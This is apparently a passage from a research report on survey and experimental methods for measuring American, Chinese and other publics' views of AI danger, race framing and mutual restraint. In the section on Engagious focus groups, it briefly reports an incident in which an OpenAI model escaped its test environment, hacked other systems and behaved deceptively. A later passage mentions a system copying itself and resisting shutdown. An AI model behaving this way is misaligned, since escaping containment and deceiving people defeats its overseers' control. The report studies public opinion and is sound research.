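Researchers could start with existing data. The American part of the nine-country survey includes the hawkishness statements, a separate statement about existential threat and a question about trust in China, but its published models don't control for party. The Chicago Council's 2026 survey recorded party and included questions about the threat from AI, feelings toward China and whether the United States should cooperate with China or limit its power. If the same respondents answered all of these questions, the Council could already calculate the correlation between fear of AI and hawkishness toward China. But the Council asked about AI as a threat to the United States, so the answers wouldn't distinguish people who fear Chinese AI from people who fear AI from any country.

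A decisive test needs a new survey of about 2,000 Americans from a probability panel, using the model questionnaire described earlier. Its first three questions measure the expectation that American or Chinese AI will escape human control and kill on a large scale. The main regression would be:

hawkishness toward China = a + b × fear of uncontrolled AI + party + ideology + age + sex + education + worry about unrelated threats

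The measure of hawkishness should not mention AI. It could combine the Council's question about whether to cooperate with China or limit its power with questions about military spending and trade. Half the statements should favour cooperation, so that respondents who tend to agree with any statement don't appear hawkish. Expressing fear and hawkishness in standard deviations would make b comparable to a correlation.

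A clearly negative b would support the prediction that fear of AI softens hostility toward China, and a clearly positive b the prediction that the fear spreads to China. With a design effect like AP-NORC's, 2,000 interviews would give b a margin of error of roughly 0.06. Researchers could then treat the two attitudes as practically unrelated if the whole confidence interval fell between −0.1 and 0.1, a threshold they should set in advance.

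They should then rerun the regression with the fourth question, about the Chinese government using AI to kill Americans, added. If b is positive without that question but close to zero with it, people who fear AI are probably more hawkish because they also tend to fear how China would use it. Adding an interaction between the two fears would show whether people who fear only uncontrolled AI are less hawkish toward China than people who fear both.

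Even this regression could not show which attitude came first. Someone might distrust China and begin to fear AI because Chinese companies are building it. Interviewing the same people before and after an alarming event, such as the warnings of September 2026, would show whether those whose fear of AI rose the most also changed their views of China. Researchers could also try to raise fear of AI themselves by having randomly chosen respondents read about its dangers.

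## Experiments that compare a common danger with a race

A survey experiment can show whether fear of AI changes what people want from China. The useful experiment compares two frames (ways of presenting an issue that stress some considerations over others). One frame presents AI as a danger common to the United States and China, and the other presents it as a race between them. The common-danger hypothesis predicts that the first frame will make people more willing to restrain AI jointly. Only one published experiment seems to have tested anything close to this, and its best-known result is much smaller than it sounds.

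### Designing a fair comparison

The texts that participants read should differ only in the frame. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 41% when the text presented the weapons as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when it presented them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers. Because the texts differed in both the weapons' purpose and their effectiveness, we can't tell from those two figures which change persuaded people.

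A text about a race can easily differ from one about a common danger in length, in the harm it describes and in who gives the warning. The texts below keep all three nearly the same.

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Control | "Many experts expect advanced AI within 20 years." |
| Common danger | The control text, then: "They warn that a system built in either the United States or China could escape human control and devastate both countries." |
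| Race | The control text, then: "They warn that whichever of the United States and China builds it first could use it to devastate the other." |
| Both | The control text, then both warnings in random order |

If support for a joint ban is higher after the danger text than after the race text, the control group shows whether the danger text raised it or the race text lowered it.

Researchers should also preregister the experiment, which means publicly recording the outcomes and comparisons before collecting any data. Three texts and two outcomes give six comparisons with the control group. If no text had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶, treating the comparisons as independent). A researcher who chose what to report after seeing the results could present that comparison as the finding.

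These experiments need separate outcome questions about cooperating and competing, since many people want both. The model questionnaire's three questions about a five-year ban would measure support for restraint, and a question about spending more to stay ahead of China would measure support for competition.

After these questions, respondents should say which countries the text described as being in danger. Analysts should keep the people who answer incorrectly, because if one text is harder to follow, dropping those who misread it leaves groups that differ by more than chance. Keeping them makes the average effect smaller. If a fifth of respondents absorbed nothing from the text, an effect of 10 points among the rest would appear as 8 points overall.

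Finally, the researchers should ask everyone the same questions a few weeks later, without showing the text again, because an effect that lasts ten minutes has little bearing on whether voters would support a treaty.

### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

In 2018, YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans for Zhang and Dafoe and matched them down to a sample of 2,000. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the results of the preregistered analysis in 2019.

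All respondents read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Each of the others read one further text, which GovAI reproduces in full:

- The nationalist text (505 people) described calls for the government to invest much more in AI and keep ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
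- The war-risk text (493 people) warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they couldn't fully understand or control, and that a conflict could escalate rapidly to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk's warning that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text (492 people) repeated the war-risk paragraph but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but also said that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

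Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards.

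The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between answers about cooperation and answers about military investment. People who wanted cooperation were therefore hardly less likely than others to want military investment, which is good evidence for measuring the two separately. But the paper also reports that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured military investment too. That figure is hard to reconcile with the correlation, because about 48% of all respondents favoured military investment and the share among supporters of cooperation should have been nearly as high.

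The table gives each group's average rating, calculated from the published answers. The calculation uses the Center's method of assigning the overall average to people who answered "don't know".

| Text | Military investment | Cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| War risk | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The difference between any text and the control has a margin of error of about 0.14, before any allowance for weighting. The only larger difference was for the war-risk text, which lowered support for military investment by 0.17. The nationalist text also lowered that support slightly, the opposite of what the quoted officials wanted, but this could easily be chance. No text clearly affected support for cooperation.

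### What the reported 27% means

The share who agreed with military investment fell from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. The Center describes this war-risk effect as a 27% decrease in agreement, which readers could misread as 27% of people changing their minds or a 27-percentage-point drop in support.

The 27% is the fall in the average rating (0.17) divided by the control group's average (0.61). This ratio depends on which answer the researchers count as zero. If they had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the control group's average would have been 3.61, and the same fall would have been about 5%. Dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every answer changes neither the fall nor the standard deviation. By that measure the effect is small, about 0.15 standard deviations.

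The result could also be due to chance. If the text had no effect, a result this far from zero would occur about 1.5% of the time. That passes the 5% threshold for a single comparison, but Zhang and Dafoe made six. The Bonferroni correction, which they used elsewhere in the survey, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowers it to about 0.8%, which the result does not meet.

The Center has weaker evidence for its other claim, that people who read this text about the risks were more likely to treat cooperation and military investment as mutually exclusive. In its *Appendix C*, the correlation between the two answers is −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group, a difference well within sampling error.

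The common-humanity text had very little effect, although it had the same paragraph about catastrophic war as the war-risk text. If the difference between their effects on support for military investment is real, it must come from the quotations. The war-risk text quoted Musk, who blamed competition between countries, which gave people a reason to oppose more military investment. The common-humanity text quoted Hawking, who warned about AI in general and then offered reassurance. People may also have trusted one speaker more than the other.

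This is a poor test of the common-danger hypothesis. The common-humanity text barely mentioned interests that Americans and Chinese people share, and the danger it described was mainly war between the two countries, not AI that escapes control in either. Everyone, including the control group, had also just read about an arms race. The cooperation question didn't measure support for mutual restraint, because someone can support joint research and safety standards without wanting to slow AI down.

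### Later tests of AI messages

Researchers have since tested many messages about AI, but they have mostly compared one danger with another, or dangers with benefits. No later experiment seems to have directly compared a message about a common danger with one about a race. Jungherr and colleagues, for example, left framing effects to future work in their nine-country study of military AI.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This finding is more useful to campaigners for domestic rules than to campaigners for a treaty. A country can deal with most of these harms by itself, so messages about them might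 do nothing to build support for mutual restraint.

In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad. The positive message reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidising its adoption. So a short text can change opinions about AI policy, at least immediately after people read it.

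The tone of a warning may also affect which policy people support. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI catastrophe raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while hopeful messages raised support for regulation the most. The proposed pause did not depend on China also pausing, so the result provides little evidence about support for a joint pause.

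*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries, including the United States and China, in December 2025. Respondents chose between policy packages whose features varied at random. They tended to prefer packages that put safety before innovation and that used international rather than national rules. This design measures well how much each feature of an agreement matters, but it doesn't show whether framing AI as a common danger or a race would change those preferences. Respondents had also just answered questions about whether AI was a risk and needed regulation, which may have made them think more about safety.

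Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI. In July, Engagious supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not convince conservatives. In August, it replaced them with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

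The incident may well have been more persuasive than the executives, but the dial tests can't establish that. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It also made other changes between rounds, such as acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction and replacing a weak argument about AI making people dumber with one about dehumanisation. Any of these changes could have made the August script more convincing.

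In the same focus groups, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. This is consistent with the idea that worry about China sometimes leads people to want mutual restraint, but there were few of these men.

### Reminding people how the rival sees things

A message about AI might reduce rivalry by helping people understand why the other country is afraid, but studies of the security dilemma suggest that this is hard to do.

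Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. They found security-dilemma thinking in both publics, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed their policy preferences, but often towards escalation. An American who imagines being a Chinese leader, for example, may conclude that China is about to arm and that the United States should arm first.

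Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried four other reminders in both countries, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded people that defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both sides have nuclear weapons, or that each side's fears feed the other's. None readily reduced the perception of threat.

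*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* found that perspective-taking changed little for most Americans but had a sizeable effect on independents and moderate Republicans. A treaty that had to win support from both parties would need these groups.

The failures don't rule out a common-danger frame, because someone can accept that an escaped AI system would kill people in both countries without trusting the Chinese government or sympathising with it. But they suggest that researchers should measure support for restraint directly rather than infer it from warmer feelings. An experiment by Chan and Quek (2024), summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, supports this. Messages like those the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign sentiment made Chinese citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, but did not always change their feelings towards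 that rival.

### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect they can detect with that power, at the 5% level, is:

2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/*n*)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. If about half of people say yes to a question, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points.

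| People per group | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations | In percentage points, if opinion is evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 44 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | 3 |

These figures are larger than the margins of error given earlier (4.4 points for two groups of 1,000) because an effect equal to the margin would be missed half the time. Weighting raises them further.

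Zhang and Dafoe had about 500 people in each group. If the war-risk text had an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, they had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting it. They could easily have missed effects half that size, so their results don't show that the other texts have no effect. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in 2026, has a planned sample of 1,500 participants but only 250 in each main group. It would probably miss an effect as small as the war-risk text's unless its questions or analysis reduce the noise considerably.

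Two much smaller pilots by a forum author had 39 and 40 American participants, or about 20 in each group. In one, participants answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. In the other, they imagined being president and decided whether to attack China after a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but with groups of 20, a study would miss even an effect equivalent to 20 percentage points about three times in four.

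The pilots also left little room for the exercise to increase agreement, because agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A question on which people initially disagree, such as whether to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, would have been a better test.

When small experiments do find effects, those results deserve just as much suspicion. The forum post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an earlier pilot with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the LessWrong forum. About half first considered a similar attack on China, and they rated four kinds of US-China cooperation over the next century as 5 to 9 percentage points more likely than the other participants did. They gave a robust joint pause in AI development an average chance of 19%, compared with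 13% in the other group. The combined p-value was 0.040, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur 4% of the time by chance alone.

In an experiment this small, only an unusually large estimate can pass the 5% significance test, so estimates that pass tend to exaggerate the true effect. The pilot also measured what people expected governments to do, and someone might become more confident that a pause will happen without supporting it more.

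Testing whether the danger text works less well on people who also read the race text takes many more respondents than testing its average effect. Suppose researchers divide *N* respondents equally among the four groups in the design above. The average effect compares one half of the sample with the other and has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation. The interaction is the difference between the danger text's effect on people who read the race text and its effect on people who didn't. Each of those effects compares one quarter of the sample with another, so the interaction's standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice as large.

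The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so the researchers need four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. With 2,000 respondents, they could detect an average effect of 6 points. They would need 8,000 to detect a 6-point interaction and about 32,000 to detect a 3-point one, which would occur if the race text halved a 6-point danger effect.

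A cheaper experiment gives both texts to 1,000 people and neither to another 1,000. It shows whether the two texts together raise or lower support for restraint, but not how much each contributes. The combined effect is more useful to know in practice, because voters will usually hear both sides.

### From one reading to a political argument

Most survey experiments show people a single text once. Half of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents finished the whole survey, which covered many other subjects, within 13 minutes. One reading could have a smaller effect than a political campaign, whose message people hear for months from friends as well as politicians. It could also have a larger effect, because people can ignore a campaign.

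People may be more likely to see AI as a race when they answer quickly. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, whose work included an experiment with time pressure, found that intuitive judgements favoured retaliation and deterrence, while careful thought tended towards diplomacy. If this holds for AI, people who skim a survey will seem more competitive than they would be after a long public debate.

People have also heard the race message before they take part. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers routinely invoke the race with China to argue for light regulation. Many respondents therefore learn nothing new when an experimenter presents the race as news, and a small effect may mean that the message had already influenced the control group too. The idea of a common danger has been less familiar for most of this period, so a text about it may have an advantage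 in an experiment that it would lose once everybody had heard the idea.

Competing messages can come from the rival country too. During the US-China trade war, Koo and Quek (2024) tested ways for China's government to present backing down as a win, some of which reduced opposition among Chinese respondents. But when America used the same language about itself, it could undermine that effort, even if America was the one backing down. Similarly, an American president who sold a joint AI pause as a victory over China could make it harder for Chinese leaders to defend the pause at home.

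Effects usually fade, so detecting them later takes a larger sample. An experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group to detect an effect of 6 points, but about 4,400 to detect the 3 points that might remain a month later. Some respondents will also ignore the second invitation. Researchers need fewer people if they also interview everyone before the experiment. If these earlier answers have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them removes about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49) and so roughly halves the sample needed.

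Longer and richer material might have more lasting effects than a paragraph. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing videos and newspaper opinion pieces, citing an experiment by Coppock and colleagues (2018) in which opinion pieces had long-lasting effects. They thought the material should explain that investing in military AI makes cooperation with China less likely, since many of their respondents saw no conflict between the two.

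Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated a range of political experiments in more and less abstract versions and found no evidence that openly presenting a situation as hypothetical changed the results in any important way. Adding detail weakened the effects, and naming real countries or leaders mattered in some situations. For AI experiments, these findings favour short texts and mean that "China" and "a rival country" need testing as separate versions.

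An escaped AI system could still be an exception, because many people doubt that it could happen. Engagious found that its participants dismissed catastrophic risks as conjecture until they heard about the OpenAI incident. A randomized experiment could present the same account of that incident to one group as a real event and to another as something that might happen. If support for a joint ban rose only in the first group, polls taken before such an incident would be a poor guide to opinion afterward.

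## Measuring opinion in China

Mutual restraint would need China's agreement as well as America's, but researchers know much less about what Chinese people think of AI than about what Americans think. Pollsters need permission to run surveys, and they mostly reach people who are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Those people get much of their news from state-controlled media, and some may hide their opinions.

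### Who may ask, and who answers

Chinese regulations bar foreign organisations from running surveys themselves, so these organisations must work through licensed domestic firms. Officials can also reject surveys on social subjects.

Researchers do seem able to ask people in China about AI risk, at least. Zhang (2026), in *Data for*, describes an online experiment from April 2026 that gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks from sources such as scientists, governments and AI companies, and then asked them questions, including about their fear of AI. More political questions are harder to find. No published survey seems to have asked Chinese people whether their government would keep an AI agreement, although America's New Majority Project asked Americans whether the Chinese Communist Party would keep one.

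Online samples are another problem because they can overrepresent educated people. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing runs the best-known Chinese survey on security. For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), CISS surveyed 2,662 people, with quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence, but apparently not for education. About 85% of the sample had at least a vocational college degree, a far larger share than in the adult population. Only 82 people, or 3%, had a middle school education or less.

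Weighting can't do much about this. If half of Chinese adults had that little schooling, each of those 82 people would have to count about 16 times. Education also affects the answers. When CISS asked how China should handle disagreements with other countries, 59% of the least educated group wanted to rely mainly on China's own strength, compared with 38% of people with a master's degree or doctorate. A sample like this one probably makes the public look more willing to work through international institutions than it is.

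Telephone surveys reach people who would never join an online panel. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a survey that dialled mobile numbers at random and interviewed 1,002 adults from April to June 2025. But people who worry about surveillance may be even more careful with a live interviewer than with a web form.

### What people hear and what they will admit

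Chinese officials promote AI as a source of economic growth. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared concern about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. A person who has rarely heard the case against AI can sincerely report little fear of it, and no questioning technique will change that answer, because the person isn't hiding any worry.

Reading a few news reports can change how Chinese respondents rate the United States. In an experiment for CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), people who read no news gave the United States an average rating of 41 out of 100. The average was 35 after negative reports, 48 after positive ones and 50 after neutral ones. Neutral reports may have raised the rating because people already had more negative coverage in mind.

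A separate problem is that respondents may conceal their views, and this probably varies by question. Some questions have a safe answer because the government has taken a position. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi Jinping has called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI and for a global governance framework, so respondents can safely support both. It is riskier to say that the Chinese government is failing to control Chinese AI.

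This matters when a pollster swaps the countries in the model questionnaire described earlier to use it in China. Respondents could freely say that an American system might escape and kill people, but might hesitate to say the same of a Chinese system. They would then appear to fear only the rival's AI, even if they privately thought both countries' systems equally dangerous.

### The list experiment

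A list experiment lets people express a sensitive opinion without stating it. Researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group reads several harmless statements, and each person says how many they accept, but not which ones. The other group reads the same statements plus a sensitive one. The share of people who accept the sensitive statement is then:

average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

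Suppose the harmless statements are "I like spicy food", "I would rather live by the sea than in the mountains" and "I enjoy getting up early", and the sensitive one is "The government is losing control of AI." If people agree with an average of 1.60 statements on the short list and 1.95 on the long one, about 35% agree with the sensitive statement. If 15% agree with it when asked directly, about 20% of the population is hiding that opinion.

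The anonymity makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the 35% has a margin of error of about 8 points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of less than 2 points. The method also doesn't hide the answers of people who accept every statement on the long list, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that few people would accept together. Researchers also have to assume that the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the others.

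Chinese list experiments have mostly measured support for the government. *Support for government in China*, by the anthropologist Hickel, compares five of them. In the oldest, which used data from 2013, direct questions overstated trust in the national government by only 4 percentage points. The four later ones found that between 62% and 77% of people trusted or supported the national government or its leaders. The 77% comes from *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022), which concludes that a majority trusts the central government even though people overreport their trust. The most recent experiment, with data from 2020, put support for Xi at 65% to 70%, compared with about 94% when people were asked directly.

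Estimates of concealment therefore range from 4 points to nearly 30. The low figure is less convincing because one of the harmless statements in the 2013 survey was about attending a sports match every week, which other people could check. The high figure could still be too low if some respondents feared that the authorities could see even their counts.

None of these results can be used to correct polls about AI, because AI is much less dangerous to discuss than Xi. Comparing groups and ignoring the totals doesn't avoid the problem either. In a study of political trust in China, Lü and Yang found it hard to predict whether concealment would make a link between two attitudes look stronger or weaker than it is. To learn whether Chinese people think their government can control AI, a pollster would need to run a list experiment on that question.

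### Students at two elite universities

The most detailed published answers about AI catastrophe come from students. Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, about half from each, and reported the results in *Survey*, an article published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. They recruited the students in April 2024 through "Treehole", online forums that only current students can enter. Each participant received between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat.

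| Question or statement | Yes or agree | Neutral or unsure | No or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
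| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 12% | 7% |

The article's summary misprints the 60.7% who disagreed about cooperation as "7 percent" and the 85.3% who wanted regulation as "31 percent", so these results are best quoted from the body of the article.

The pause would have been worldwide, so the question comes close to measuring support for mutual restraint, although it didn't mention verification. Americans were much more supportive of a similar pause, with 58% to 61% in favor in a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Corvino and Li. They also cite a survey of Chinese people by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, in which 27% wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. If those groups don't overlap, they total about a third, so the students' 35% doesn't look peculiar to elite universities. In the same survey, 91% wanted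 ethics, safety and governance rules to be mandatory for large models used in social services.

Students seem to have thought an AI catastrophe unlikely. They ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults gave a similar answer to a nearly identical question. But when the students chose the most concerning risk from AI, existential risk came second, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The survey also asked how worried they were about a threat to humanity but reported the answers as agreement and disagreement, so some of the 64% may have believed in the threat without worrying about it.

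The result on cooperation is the most encouraging for supporters of a treaty. A habit of agreeing with any statement can't have inflated it, because students showed that they thought cooperation necessary by disagreeing that AI would be safe without it. But students who thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two countries did should also have disagreed. Thinking cooperation necessary also doesn't imply wanting to slow down, since at least a quarter of the students disagreed with the statement but did not support the pause.

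Cooperation and regulation were also the two subjects on which Corvino and Li thought students might have given politically acceptable answers. The students had supplied their WeChat IDs to get paid, which weakened their anonymity. If 28% of them had hidden their real opinion on each question, about as many as seem to do so about Xi, a majority would still have wanted regulation, but only about a third would have thought cooperation necessary for safety. The share was probably lower, but concealment could plausibly have made a slight minority view on cooperation look like a majority view.

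The survey is weak evidence of what Chinese people in general think. Its respondents were young, highly educated and interested enough to take part, and they answered more than two years before the warnings of September 2026. It is more useful as a rough guide to the views of people who may later run Chinese ministries and AI laboratories, though those views may change before then.

### Liking AI products and fearing loss of control

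International surveys regularly find Chinese people among the most enthusiastic about AI. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites, more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. In a 2025 report by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 88% of Chinese respondents intentionally used AI, compared with 48% of Americans.

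Someone can like a translation app and still worry that a far more capable system might escape control. In the nine-country study of military AI, Chinese respondents' agreement averaged 5.24 out of 7 for statements about AI's benefits and 4.56 for statements about its risks, both above the midpoint. Asterisk adds that apparent enthusiasm may partly be fear of being left behind. Because of mass layoffs in the 1990s, many Chinese workers came to treat each economic change as the "last bus", which they had to board whether they liked it or not. The magazine argues that most survey questions can't distinguish this feeling from excitement. This reading of the history is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how common the feeling is.

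The CISS survey of July and September 2025 included a direct question about loss of control. Its 2,000 respondents rated how threatening 17 challenges were to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Challenge | Average rating |
|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 |
| Taiwan Strait situation | 3.23 |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 |
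| Uncontrolled general AI and superintelligent AI | 2.86 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 |

Uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth of the 17. Nearly 30% of respondents rated it a high or very high threat, compared with nearly 60% for competition with the United States. Respondents rated nuclear war even lower than uncontrolled AI, so they were probably judging how likely each event was as well as how much harm it would do.

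Like the Chicago Council's question, this one asks only about danger to one country, which weakens it as a measure of the shared-threat view. Its wording may also have confused respondents. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control". A pollster would do better to describe an event, such as a system copying itself to other computers and resisting shutdown. CISS had listed no newer edition of its public opinion survey by late November 2026, so these figures don't reflect that autumn's news.

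Chinese respondents also appear to favour international rules less than people elsewhere do. In the seven-country experiment on policy packages from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. The Chinese respondents leaned towards safety over innovation, but this preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

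Chinese respondents expressed the strongest general support for regulating AI, at 5.59 out of 7. This is weaker evidence than their choices, because they also rated every package higher than people in other countries did, which probably reflects how they use rating scales. The packages covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and someone who wants Beijing to write the rules for Chinese workplaces might still accept a treaty on superintelligence.

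### Washington as a threat and a partner

Most Chinese people distrust the United States but don't rule out working with it. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,506 adults, conducted between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026 for Emory University and the Carter Center, a nonprofit that works on peace and health. In the survey, 73% agreed that the United States threatens China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller survey that summer. Yet 71% saw common interests with the United States in global security, and 68% saw them in technological innovation. At least 41% must therefore have seen both a threat from the United States and common interests with it in technology.

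That overlap resembles the American pattern of wanting both oversight and leadership. But it doesn't show support for limits on AI, because respondents could have been thinking of joint research or access to American chips.

In the telephone survey, Kafura and colleagues found that 61% of respondents wanted China to combine friendly cooperation with limits on American power, as appropriate. Another 23% wanted mainly cooperation and 15% mainly limits. These figures aren't comparable to the 57% of Americans who chose cooperation with China in 2026, because the American question had no mixed option.

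### What public opinion could change

Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out, and no opposition party could campaign against an AI treaty. Public opinion could still matter if it made a policy harder to enforce or made a concession to Washington look humiliating.

Several organisations that study Chinese opinion believe that leaders take it into account. The Carter Center's *Center Experts Share What China Actually Thinks* says that public opinion shapes how Beijing defines threats and adjusts its foreign policy. *Public Opinion in China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that opinion can diverge from the party line and that understanding it could reveal some of the constraints on policy. Neither organisation ties these general claims to a decision about AI.

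The government's behaviour is better evidence that officials care about public opinion. They have deleted posts about self-driving car crashes, which they would have little reason to do if they didn't care what people thought. They have also begun to address AI's effects on jobs and mental health more directly, which suggests that they expect discontent. CISS says that one of its aims is to advise decision-makers, so somebody in government may read its polls. But its surveys are also meant to present Chinese views to foreigners, which gives it a reason to publish results that help China's image.

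The same censorship shows that leaders try to manage opinion, though they don't always succeed. Asterisk reports that in January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a popular 1999 song about Windows 98 and a bright future, as "New Bot", which celebrated AI and robots but flopped. That year people also rushed to install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones and laptops despite repeated official warnings about its security. If Beijing agreed to limit AI, it might therefore have more trouble with people who wanted the newest tools than with people who feared them.

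The government's influence over opinion looks strongest on foreign policy. The telephone survey was under way on 12 May 2025, when China and the United States announced a trade deal. Kafura and colleagues found that support for a policy of friendly cooperation was 18% before the announcement and 28% after it. If about half of the interviews fell on each side of that date, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 points, so the rise is probably real. However, people who answered later may have differed from those who answered earlier.

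A joint AI pause could win acceptance in the same way, but unlike a tariff cut, many Chinese people could see it as one more American attempt to hold their country back, especially if the United States had proposed it and was ahead at the time. In the 2025 CISS survey, 79% thought the United States was trying to contain China's development, and 85% supported retaliation against American tariffs, most often to protect national dignity. Chinese leaders would find a pause easier to defend if inspectors visibly entered American data centres too.

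## Measuring opinion in other countries

An agreement between the United States and China would also depend on other countries. If they stayed outside it, developers could move their work to data centres there. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI needs, so their governments could help enforce limits or undermine them. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks all governments could in principle agree to prohibit superintelligence, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. But a government might accept this argument and still reject an agreement that kept its own companies behind American and Chinese ones.

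Many people in these countries see the AI race as one between other countries. The Star's *Most Europeans want to keep same distance between US and China* (2025) reports a poll in nine EU countries for the French magazine Le Grand Continent. Of those polled, 55% wanted to keep an equal distance from the United States and China, about a fifth preferred to align with the United States, and 4% with China.

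Pollsters therefore need different questions to measure the rivalry view outside the United States and China. A French respondent may want Europe to catch up, or may think that the contest itself is the danger. People may also fear a rival other than China. In the nine-country study of military AI, distrust of Russia predicted support for military AI in four European countries, while distrust of China did not. A pollster could replace the fifth question of the model questionnaire with three ratings: how important it is that the United States is ahead of China, that China is ahead of the United States, and that the respondent's own country has advanced AI of its own. In the policy questions, the pollster could ask whether the respondent's country should join a ban if both powers, only one, or neither had joined.

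### Who people think is ahead

In June 2026 the London firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, Politico, 2026) reports that majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam, and just over half of Americans, saw the United States as the dominant AI power. In the other 11 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, more people named China. Only 23% of Germans named the United States.

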